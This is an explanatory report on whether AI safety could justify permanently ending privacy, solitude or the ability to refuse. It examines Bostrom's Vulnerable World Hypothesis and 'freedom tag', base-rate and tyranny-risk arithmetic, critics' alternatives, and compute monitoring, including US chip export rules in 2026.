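# Whether AI safety can justify the permanent loss of privacy, solitude or refusal in everyday life

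## The question, and what privacy, solitude and refusal mean

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse an AI system or the system itself malfunctions. Much of the work consists of testing AI systems, changing how they are trained and restricting what they can do. Some of it involves collecting information about people. A company may scan what its customers ask a chatbot, and a government may want to know who owns the computers that run AI. The question is whether preventing harm from AI could ever justify measures that permanently end everyone's privacy, solitude or ability to refuse.

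The phrase "AI safety measure" can cover very different rules. One imagined rule requires data centre owners to tell a regulator each year how many AI chips they hold and who rents them. Another requires every adult to wear a device that records sound and images, much like the monitor the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in a thought experiment, and makes removing it a crime. Both rules could have the same purpose, such as stopping someone from building a weapon with the help of AI. The chip rule would require a company to do some paperwork and perhaps reveal a trade secret, while the recording rule would leave nobody with any time unrecorded.

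### Privacy and solitude

The modern legal idea of privacy owes a great deal to Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, two Boston lawyers worried about cameras and gossip columns. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), they argued that the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, already contained a general right "to be let alone". Courts stopped strangers from printing other people's letters and diaries, and usually explained this as a protection of property. Warren and Brandeis thought the explanation did not fit. If a man noted in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day, the law would forbid a stranger to publish even that fact, though the sentence has no literary value. They reasoned that the thing worth protecting was the domestic occurrence rather than the man's prose and, more fundamentally, his power to decide how far his thoughts and feelings reach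 other people.

Parts of their argument bear directly on safety monitoring, although their target was the press and not the state. They held that good motives are no defence, because the intrusion is just as complete without malice. They also noticed that a new device can bypass consent. An agreement with the photographer could protect a person as long as a portrait required her to sit for it, but once cameras could take pictures secretly, there was no agreement to rely on. They did not claim that the right was absolute. It gave way to matters of public interest and to testimony in court, and it ended where the person had published the facts or consented to publication. They thought it would be difficult to draw, in advance of experience, the exact line at which individual dignity must yield to public welfare.

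Warren and Brandeis named solitude beside privacy, as something modern life had made more necessary, but they did not define it. Alan Westin, an American scholar of privacy, did so in his book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). People usually cite Westin for one idea: privacy is the claim to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about oneself. As Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, points out, his full definition goes further. It also treats privacy as a condition a person enters, "the voluntary and temporary withdrawal of a person from the general society", and it names four such conditions:

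- *Solitude*: the person is alone and free from the observation of others.
- *Intimacy*: a couple, a family or a few friends are together and free from outside observation.
- *Anonymity*: the person is in public, but nobody identifies them. This is why people tell strangers on trains what they would not tell a colleague.
- *Reserve*: others see and know the person, who still holds something back, and they have the tact not to press.

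Monitoring affects these states in different ways. A microphone in the kitchen ends solitude and intimacy there, and a camera that recognizes faces ends anonymity in the street. Reserve, unlike the other three, depends on what Westin called the "willing discretion" of other people, which a recorder can't exercise.

Privacy is control over who can observe a person or obtain and use information about them. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, restated his definition to include what others do with the information once they have it. Solitude is being unobserved by anyone, including a machine that could report what it sees. Machines are included because the ability to check a recording gives someone power, even though most recordings go unheard. *Privacy*, a chapter on surveillance, makes this point about bulk collection, in which a state gathers communications without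 selecting most of them for scrutiny. Officials may gain control simply because they could read a message.

Psychologists use "solitude" to mean something else. Weinstein, Hansen and Nguyen, in *Definitions of Solitude in Everyday Life*, interviewed adults aged 19 to 80 and concluded that solitude is a state in which a person's main relationship is with the self, so someone absorbed in thought on a crowded bus may be in solitude. That is a reasonable account of an experience, but a person can have that experience while being watched. For example, a woman may feel alone because she has forgotten the recorder on her wall.

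There is an old dispute about whether privacy is a matter of control. If it is, a person who freely tells everyone everything has lost no privacy. Critics find this absurd, because that person has chosen to give privacy up. Austin settles the dispute by separating the choice from the thing chosen. The individual makes the choice, but a state of privacy has to be available to choose. She compares this to a neighbourhood whose three grocery shops sell no fresh vegetables. Residents can choose among the shops, and better labels would inform them better, but they still couldn't buy fresh vegetables. Similarly, if every available chatbot has the same monitoring, a consent form can inform users about it but can't give them a chatbot without it.

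### Refusal

In this report, refusal means a person's ability to decline or leave a monitored system without losing something needed for ordinary life. In AI research, the word often means that a chatbot turns down a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses it that way, but notes that other scholars apply it to people who resist a technology.

People who refuse a system may understand it very well. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) found that participants deliberately declined some AI tools, knowing that such systems have a record of bias against disabled people. The same study describes their dealings with AI hiring systems as forced interdependence with tools that might discriminate against them. Applicants can refuse a writing aid more easily than software they have to get through to be hired.

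The hard part of the definition is "something needed for ordinary life". *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how internet use has changed from an option into "a de facto obligation", which can happen without any single law requiring it. But a condition of access does not always violate a right. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog cites a 1985 decision in which the European Commission of Human Rights held that a compulsory school uniform did not violate the right to education. The post raises the question of whether the same reasoning would permit compulsory internet use for schooling. The comparison is weaker for a monitored system, because a school cannot learn from a uniform what a pupil reads or asks at home.

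Money may also determine who can refuse, even when the same rule applies to everyone. Westin observed that the wealthy can keep sensitive facts from the authorities because they do not need public support, while people in need "must disclose or go without".

### Losing one and keeping the others

If somebody publishes the husband's diary in Warren and Brandeis's example, he loses privacy but keeps his solitude and the ability to refuse. He wrote the diary alone and can be alone again, and nobody obliges him to use any system.

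An elderly woman installs a camera that alerts her daughter if she falls. She decides who receives the pictures, and she can unplug it whenever she likes. She has given up solitude in her sitting room but kept control over the information and the ability to refuse.

Suppose an employment office accepts applications only through an online assistant that checks every message for abuse. An applicant keeps her privacy, because the check runs on her own laptop and passes nothing on without her permission. She also keeps her solitude, because she is alone when she shuts the laptop. But she has lost the ability to refuse, because she cannot look for work without the assistant.

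Having one of the three also does not restore another. *Data Leverage* (2020) cites a finding that only a minority of people who deleted an app tried to close their accounts or remove their data, so the rest believed they had left while their profiles remained. They had refused the app without regaining privacy. The philosopher Beate Rössler, whom Austin cites, gives the starker example of a person who has fallen into a crevice. She is alone and out of everyone's reach, but few would say she has privacy, because she cannot choose to let anybody in.

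The three support each other, though. For Warren and Brandeis, a person's consent ends the claim to privacy, which is fair if the person could have said no. When people can't refuse, their consent proves very little, and requiring it no longer protects their privacy or solitude.

### From watching models to watching everyone

AI safety measures differ most in whom they bring under observation. The examples below run from the narrowest group to the widest.

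| Under observation | Example | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | A company logs what its own model does in tests | The model's behaviour |
| Developers | Inspectors visit a company that trains large models | Business secrets, and how employees work |
| Hardware owners | Data centres report their chips to a regulator | Who owns or rents computing power |
| Customers | A company scans conversations with its chatbot | Questions, plans and confessions |
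| Everyone | Every adult wears a recorder | Nearly everything people do and say |

An argument for a chip register rests on different facts from an argument for the recorder. Evidence that a register would expose a hidden data centre has no bearing on whether recordings from kitchens would expose a murderer. The two measures also affect different people. Warren and Brandeis thought that a candidate for public office had given up part of the claim to live unobserved. A company that enters a dangerous trade and accepts inspection as a condition has done something similar, but nobody accepts such a condition by being born. The wider the group, the larger the share of people in it who will never do anything dangerous but will still be observed and risk false suspicion.

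Westin wrote that officials in a democracy must carry out surveillance of "properly identified" anti-social activity. This is targeted monitoring, which starts from a suspicion, whereas universal monitoring observes a whole population without one. A case for targeted monitoring therefore does not justify universal monitoring, and a person who finds the wearable recorder intolerable has not yet given a reason to oppose chip reporting.

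The rows of the table overlap in practice. A company that logs the conversations of a model in public use also logs what its customers say. A hardware register covers a limited number of firms as long as dangerous AI needs a data centre, but it would reach into households if an ordinary laptop were enough. Anyone judging a measure has to ask whom it covers now and whom it would cover after such a change.

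### Two meanings of "permanent"

A measure may be permanent in law, because the statute sets no date or condition on which it lapses, or permanent in practice, because there is no practical way to reverse it, whatever the statute provides. A parliament can repeal an open-ended chip register next year and leave little behind except old files. A recording law that expires after two years may still leave widely distributed copies of the recordings, devices built into walls, and agencies that no longer know how to work without recordings.

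Habits can also make a change hard to reverse. Austin describes how a norm against sharing some kind of information shifts once enough people share it anyway, and others then find it harder to decline. She also stresses that privacy depends heavily on ordinary surroundings, such as doors that close or shops that take cash. A society that stopped providing these would have to rebuild them to reverse the change, and by then few people might miss them.

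A permanent measure needs more justification than an emergency one because it rests on claims about the future. Somebody who proposes six months of monitoring has to show that a danger exists now and that no better tool is available. If that turns out to be wrong, the monitoring stops and the damage is limited. Permanent monitoring requires that, from then on, the danger persists, no gentler method appears, and whoever inherits the recordings is as trustworthy as the people who first asked for them. Nobody can have good evidence for all of this when the measure begins, and discovering a mistake later does not help much if there is no practical way to reverse the measure. The loss also differs in kind. On Westin's account, people move in and out of privacy all their lives. An emergency measure interrupts that movement, while permanent universal monitoring makes it impossible, including for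 people not yet born.

Advocates of permanent measures may reply that a catastrophe can be irreversible too. If AI made it possible to kill people on a scale from which no society could recover, ending protection too early would also be a mistake that nobody could correct. This is a serious argument for permanence, but a measure that a legislature renews every few years can last as long as the danger does. Advocates must therefore also show that later generations, who will know more, could not safely decide for themselves, perhaps because even a short lapse would be fatal.

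### What a justification has to show

Anyone who proposes to take away privacy, solitude or refusal in the name of AI safety must show that the danger is real, that the measure reduces it, that nothing less intrusive would be enough, and that the measure's own dangers are smaller than the danger it removes. Courts ask similar questions in a stricter form, the proportionality test.

To call a danger real, and not just conceivable, we need an account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and how likely it is. Whether a measure would prevent the harm is a separate question, and a frightening danger is no evidence that it would. Requiring every adult to wear a recorder would not prevent the harm if no one reviewed the recordings in time, or if the person who would cause it had learned to defeat the device.

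A measure can pass both of those tests and still fail on necessity. If chip reporting or better safeguards in the models would reduce the danger as much, the recorder is unjustified even if it works. To show that the recorder is necessary, its advocates have to show where each alternative falls short.

The last comparison is the easiest to leave out, because the people who design a safety measure are thinking about the danger it is meant to stop. Monitoring also creates dangers, including false accusations, leaks, and officials using the recordings against their opponents. If the measure is permanent, any estimate of these dangers has to cover future governments too.

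## The argument that catastrophic risk requires watching everyone

The best-known argument for watching everyone comes from a paper about technology in general. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if somebody invented a means of mass destruction that almost anyone could use. Bostrom, who worked at Oxford at the time, treats AI as one possible source of such trouble among several. His argument matters for AI safety because an AI system might give millions of people a skill that only a few experts have now, such as making a dangerous virus. It runs roughly like this:

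1. If invention continues, somebody may discover a technology that lets one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials that are easy to get.
2. In a large population, a few people would use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and other narrow measures would not reliably stop them.
4. States would therefore have to intercept these people before they act, which is preventive policing.
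5. Nobody knows beforehand who they are, so states would have to watch everyone.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball mainly through luck rather than technology policy.

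Bostrom's main illustration is an altered history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would then be unable to persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but shards would remain for years and some people would hide their batteries. After a few cities had been destroyed, Bostrom expects informant networks, police raids on homes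 and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, such as murder. Governments cannot reliably solve problems together when their vital security is at stake. Motives also vary widely, so some people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly hurt them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible reasons.

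"Devastation" is defined as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

A technology can reach that level by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, since only one such group would have to succeed.

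Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers that watching individuals would do little to prevent. Powerful states may have strong reasons to strike first, millions of people may each add a little to a shared harm such as global warming, and a new technology may cause an unforeseen accident. Bostrom's example of AI danger is a race in which a developer launches a system before it is safe for fear that a rival will overtake it. He classes this with the first-strike problem because the danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. Recording every household would not change those incentives, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse. The case for watching everyone therefore depends on the danger from individuals and small groups, and does not address the danger from a reckless AI company.

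### Why Bostrom finds the narrower measures insufficient

Stopping all technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe if anyone managed it. He is more hopeful about slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This delays the danger but doesn't remove it if destroying remains easier than protecting even once both kinds of technology are mature.

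Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives so that half as many were willing to cause mass destruction would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful the new weapon would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone, and he treats these possibilities as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could therefore lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers is a small change compared with that range, so in most cases enough of them would remain.

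Other measures have more obvious gaps. Censorship does not stop another scientist from making the same discovery. Restricting materials works if a weapon requires plutonium, but not if it can be made from something as common as glass. Threats of punishment do not deter someone who is ready to die. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to further action.

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines. But he objects that none of these would protect against every dangerous technology that might be invented. That is a very high standard. A person may want protection from a particular danger without demanding protection from every conceivable one, and a particular danger often has a bottleneck.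 For instance, if a harmful AI system can run only in a large data centre, governments can monitor chips instead of people.

The argument for building surveillance early is that there may be no time to build it later. Bostrom thinks that if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained a week later how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale, governments might have days or even hours to respond. A reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, so they would have to build it before they knew whether they needed it. He suggests that they could keep it on standby and use only a fraction of its power. A particular vulnerability can close once a good defence exists, but the system could still last indefinitely, because a year without disaster would never prove that the next discovery was harmless.

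### The freedom tag

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the Orwellian names are intentional, to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system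 could be used.

To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors both watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also outlines a version in which the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens and forwards the case to the authorities only if at least ten of them vote to do so.

These protections preserve some privacy by limiting what an officer learns about a stranger. They do not preserve solitude, because a machine that can report the wearer goes with them into every room. People could not refuse monitoring either, and neither could whole countries. Bostrom argues that if one malicious act could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens out of respect for their freedom or constitutional right to privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. Other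 governments would have grounds for complaint, and a strong global authority could compel the state to comply.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person a year, the whole world could live under this system for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In 2019 this was true at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but false at market exchange rates. Covering about 7.7 billion people would have cost about US$1.08 trillion, which was about 0.8 per cent of GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly US$135 trillion) and about 1.2 per cent at market rates (a little under US$90 trillion). Covering 8 billion people would cost US$1.12 trillion, which is less than 1 per cent only if GDP exceeds US$112 trillion. GDP at market rates reached that level only around the middle of the 2020s. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and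 chips, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers.

The US$140 is also an assumption about future prices, and it leaves little for staff. One officer for every 100 people, paid US$14,000 a year, would use up the entire budget, so the software would have to dismiss almost everything by itself.

Bostrom adds that the system would plausibly save money at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But he also says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Much of the saving would come from using the tag against burglary and fraud, which do not threaten civilization.

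### What Bostrom claims and what readers have heard

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Arguing for it is not a primary purpose of the paper. He says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides of surveillance and global governance, and warns readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak. He does briefly note that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, that majorities could impose their views on every part of life, and that people who felt permanently on the record might become bland and cautious. He concludes that the hypothesis supplies a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, one that counts in its favour but that others may outweigh, and the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance".

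Press reports often left out these qualifications. Futurism referred to the kind of surveillance Bostrom "is proposing". *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, reported that he had suggested fitting everyone with tags, although he told the newspaper in a late April 2019 interview that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Cherwell also quoted him as saying that "if we are lucky" surveillance and global governance might be the only ways to survive a black ball. He probably said or meant "unlucky".

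Critics have made related mistakes. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok writes that Bostrom "argues for enlarged state capacity", omitting the paper's point that other reasons might outweigh his. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, says that two other critics, Hobson and Corry, also misunderstood the paper. As Ćirković reads it, the measures would become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat.

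Some of the confusion about Bostrom's position comes from how he presents it. In a box of policy implications at the start of the paper, he writes that general protection from easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He is stating what such protection would require, but a hurried reader could easily think he is recommending surveillance.

He gave more weight to the opposite danger in an interview with UnHerd, an online magazine, in late 2023. He said a global totalitarian surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might, if bad enough, count as an existential catastrophe, his term for human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He also said AI could make such a state more likely. Governments have long been able to collect everyone's messages but have lacked the staff to read them. AI could estimate what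 each citizen thinks of the government, combine this with facial recognition and card payments, and help a regime make itself "immune to overthrow".

### What a very accurate detector would do

Preventive policing also has to find the plotters. Suppose 8,000 people, one in a million of the world's 8 billion, are planning mass destruction, and a detector catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a tag could be this accurate.

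| | Plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 7,999,992,000 |
| Flagged | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | about 7.99 billion |

The detector flags about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter it catches, so a flagged person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter. It correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people, but they so outnumber plotters that the remaining 0.1 per cent produces far more flags than the plotters do. The table's figures are also for a single round of screening, whereas the tag would screen people all day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of wearers each day, officers would receive 8 million false alarms daily.

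Bostrom predicts that after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few great cities, a frightened public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not endorse this policy. The ratio fits another policy he mentions, under which a state jails anyone with a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. Among people exactly at that threshold, 99 would be innocent for every plotter. The detector in the example misses even this standard by a factor of ten, and its false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.01 per cent to meet it.

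A defender can answer that a flag need not lead to punishment, since the freedom officer may look, see a man mixing cake batter, and move on. Suppose officers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and keep 99 per cent of the flagged plotters. About 80,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters remain, roughly ten to one, which is a great improvement. But strangers have watched 8 million innocent people at home, and the officers have released about 80 plotters, which doubles the number who escape. Asking 100 citizens to vote on every flag would require about 800 million viewings.

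Whether 80 missed plotters are tolerable depends on the weapon. If each can destroy one city, the harm would be terrible but might stay below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If one person can kill billions, the detector has failed, because it would have to miss fewer than one plotter in 8,000 to bring the expected number of escapes below one. In discussing motives, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of attackers would remove 5 to 10 per cent of the risk. If he is right, stopping 99 per cent of them, which halves their number between six and seven times, would remove roughly a third to two thirds. That is a large benefit if the danger is real, but much smaller than the detector's 99 per cent suggests.

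### Unlimited stakes

Some versions of the argument skip these calculations, on the ground that no price is too high for the survival of humanity. The reasoning is easy to write down. If a measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *p*, and the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, then the measure is worth its cost *C* when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is unlimited, any *p* above zero is enough to justify a measure. That would justify the tag, but also a ban on locked doors or the detention of everyone who has studied biology, if each lowered the danger by at least one part in a billion. A gentler alternative wouldn't rule out a harsher measure if the harsher one gave any more protection. Because this reasoning would justify any intrusion that lowers the danger at all, it can't be used to decide which intrusions are justified.

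Bostrom's paper argues differently. He deliberately sets his threshold below extinction, and he says the case for surveillance strengthens roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. When the loss is finite, a small reduction in its probability has limited expected value. Lowering the chance of 1.2 billion deaths by one in a million is worth 1,200 lives in expectation. That is a lot, but a reasonable person could decline to put 8 billion people under lifelong observation for it, especially if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

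Anyone who treats a catastrophe as an unlimited loss has to apply the same standard to the risks of monitoring. If a permanent world tyranny would also be an unlimited loss, the same reasoning that required a monitoring system would also forbid it if it made such a tyranny even slightly more likely.

### The danger from the monitoring system

The economist Bryan Caplan had argued for taking tyranny this seriously a decade earlier in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his contribution to a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. In a passage he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks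 could be preparing the way for something worse.

In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders passes power to people who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall dangerously behind. Bostrom later argued that a general solution needs effective global governance as well as preventive policing. Global governance would remove the outside world that Caplan thought made totalitarian regimes fragile.

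Small yearly risks also add up. Suppose a universal monitoring system has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling under the control of a tyranny. The chance of this happening within a century is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.995^100). At 0.1 per cent a year it would be about 10 per cent, and at 1 per cent about 63 per cent.

The 0.5 per cent is an illustration, not an estimate. Caplan's 5 per cent over a thousand years is roughly 0.005 per cent a year if spread evenly, a hundred times lower. But he counted only worldwide tyrannies that last a thousand years, and he did not assume that everyone already wore a camera. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also warns that totalitarian actors could capture institutions built to monitor dangerous technologies, though 80,000 Hours does not think such outcomes particularly likely.

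The same arithmetic can favour monitoring. If civilization faced a 2 per cent yearly chance of devastation without it, the chance over a century would be about 87 per cent, and some people would then accept a 39 per cent chance of tyranny. Nobody knows either number, but a permanent monitoring system carries a risk of tyranny every year it exists, even if the original danger has passed.

Bostrom anticipates much of this. He calls a system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that home cameras activated only by warrant might be used lawfully for years before the temptation to misuse them became too great. As a technical safeguard, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only what a decision requires. He also argues that a careful project begun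 in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it took the place of a reckless one begun in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that a panicking government would keep the careful system's safeguards, when it could instead take over the cameras and drop the requirement for consent.

### Fewer plotters, better maps and stronger defences

Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the number of people in the apocalyptic residual as fixed. He suggests that oppression creates some of them, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death, the state sends her to forced labour, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance slides towards totalitarianism, it may produce more people like her, and the state will then demand more surveillance. The worry makes sense, but a novel is weak evidence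 of how often this happens. Bostrom's estimate about motives also weakens the objection. If halving the number of plotters removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, doubling it should not add much more than that.

Ćirković also proposes mapping future technologies before anyone builds them. He argues that researchers could work out where the black balls probably lie and avoid developing them, much as a good car mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail without knowing every part. This would catch some dangers early without anyone watching households. But attackers might be able to use a map of easy weapons to decide where to look, which was Szilard's difficulty. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) raises the same problem for "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple ways to cause enormous destruction. Sometimes knowing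 that such a recipe exists is nearly enough to find it.

Nielsen also doubts that ordinary testing can settle the hypothesis, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that it is extremely unlikely that any attainable capability would make ruin nearly inevitable, even in the present semi-anarchic condition. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this view without arguing for it. He also points out that a technology's danger depends on the circumstances. A germ is deadlier to people without immunity, and a fire spreads less in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade.

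This makes it possible to reduce the danger without finding the attacker. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where the *d* stands chiefly for defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as those that clean indoor air, which would slow an epidemic regardless of who started it. As Nielsen notes, Buterin hopes to align markets with this aim, but neither he nor Bostrom explains how. Companies have little reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and Nielsen suggests taxing developers for the harm their technologies do.

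The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation policies, which try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses where attacks would occur. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

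Bostrom's reply to all of these proposals is that a black ball of the "easy nukes" kind is by definition a technology that devastates civilization by default. If vaccines or air filters could contain a technology in time, it was never a black ball, and no filter can contain a nuclear explosion. This is logically correct, but it makes the argument for universal monitoring depend on showing that a particular danger is of this kind, which calling it catastrophic does not do. For an AI-designed germ, the advocate of the tag would have to explain why vaccines, air filters, controls on DNA synthesis and safeguards in the AI system would fail even in combination, and why cameras would succeed. Advocates of resilience also have something to prove, since a defence developed in a laboratory protects nobody until people install it.

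Nielsen asks whether somebody could design a "provably beneficial" form of surveillance, which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency have done relatively little harm to individuals, considering how much they know. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems developed with little outside oversight or competition, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. However, he offers no design, and his requirement that people keep many kinds of privacy would rule out the freedom tag as Bostrom describes it.

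## Watching chips and data centres instead of people

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone assumes a weapon that almost anybody could make, but nobody can train a leading AI model at home today. A developer needs thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Many researchers in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should control AI, would therefore monitor compute. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and they count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

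### Why hardware is easier to monitor

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through computing power. Inspectors can detect a large training run from its chips and power supply. Governments can deny people access to chips, which are physical objects, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they can perform. Only a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, so a regulator can track most new chips from the factory through those companies.

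The 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which forms of compute monitoring would be desirable. They also accepted that monitoring would miss some dangers, such as a specialized military system that needs little compute. Monitoring is also much less useful once somebody has published a dangerous model, because running a copy takes far less hardware than training the model.

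### Who would report what

Most proposals combine some of these measures:

| Measure | Who reports | Who receives the report | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers, sellers and owners of AI chips | A government or an international body | How many chips there are, where they are and who owns them |
| Location check | The chip's owner, an inspector or software on the chip | The chip's maker or a government | Whether the chip is where it should be |
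| Customer check | Data centres that rent out chips | Chip suppliers and regulators | Who the customers are and who owns them |
| Training record | AI developers and cloud companies | A regulator | How much compute a training run used |

In a simple location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That is enough to show whether the chip is in Germany or China, but not which building it is in. The check doesn't reveal what anyone has asked an AI model running on the chip.

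Training records already have some legal basis in the EU, where the AI Act (2024) requires developers to notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### US law at the end of 2026

The United States already requires customer checks at some data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports, put an interim rule into effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

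According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, regulators presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

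A student who rents a single chip is far below this limit. But a data centre operator can't tell which customers have Chinese owners without checking them all, so the checks also reach companies that have done nothing suspicious.

The Chip Security Act, which covers location checks, was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker they needed approved the plan on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

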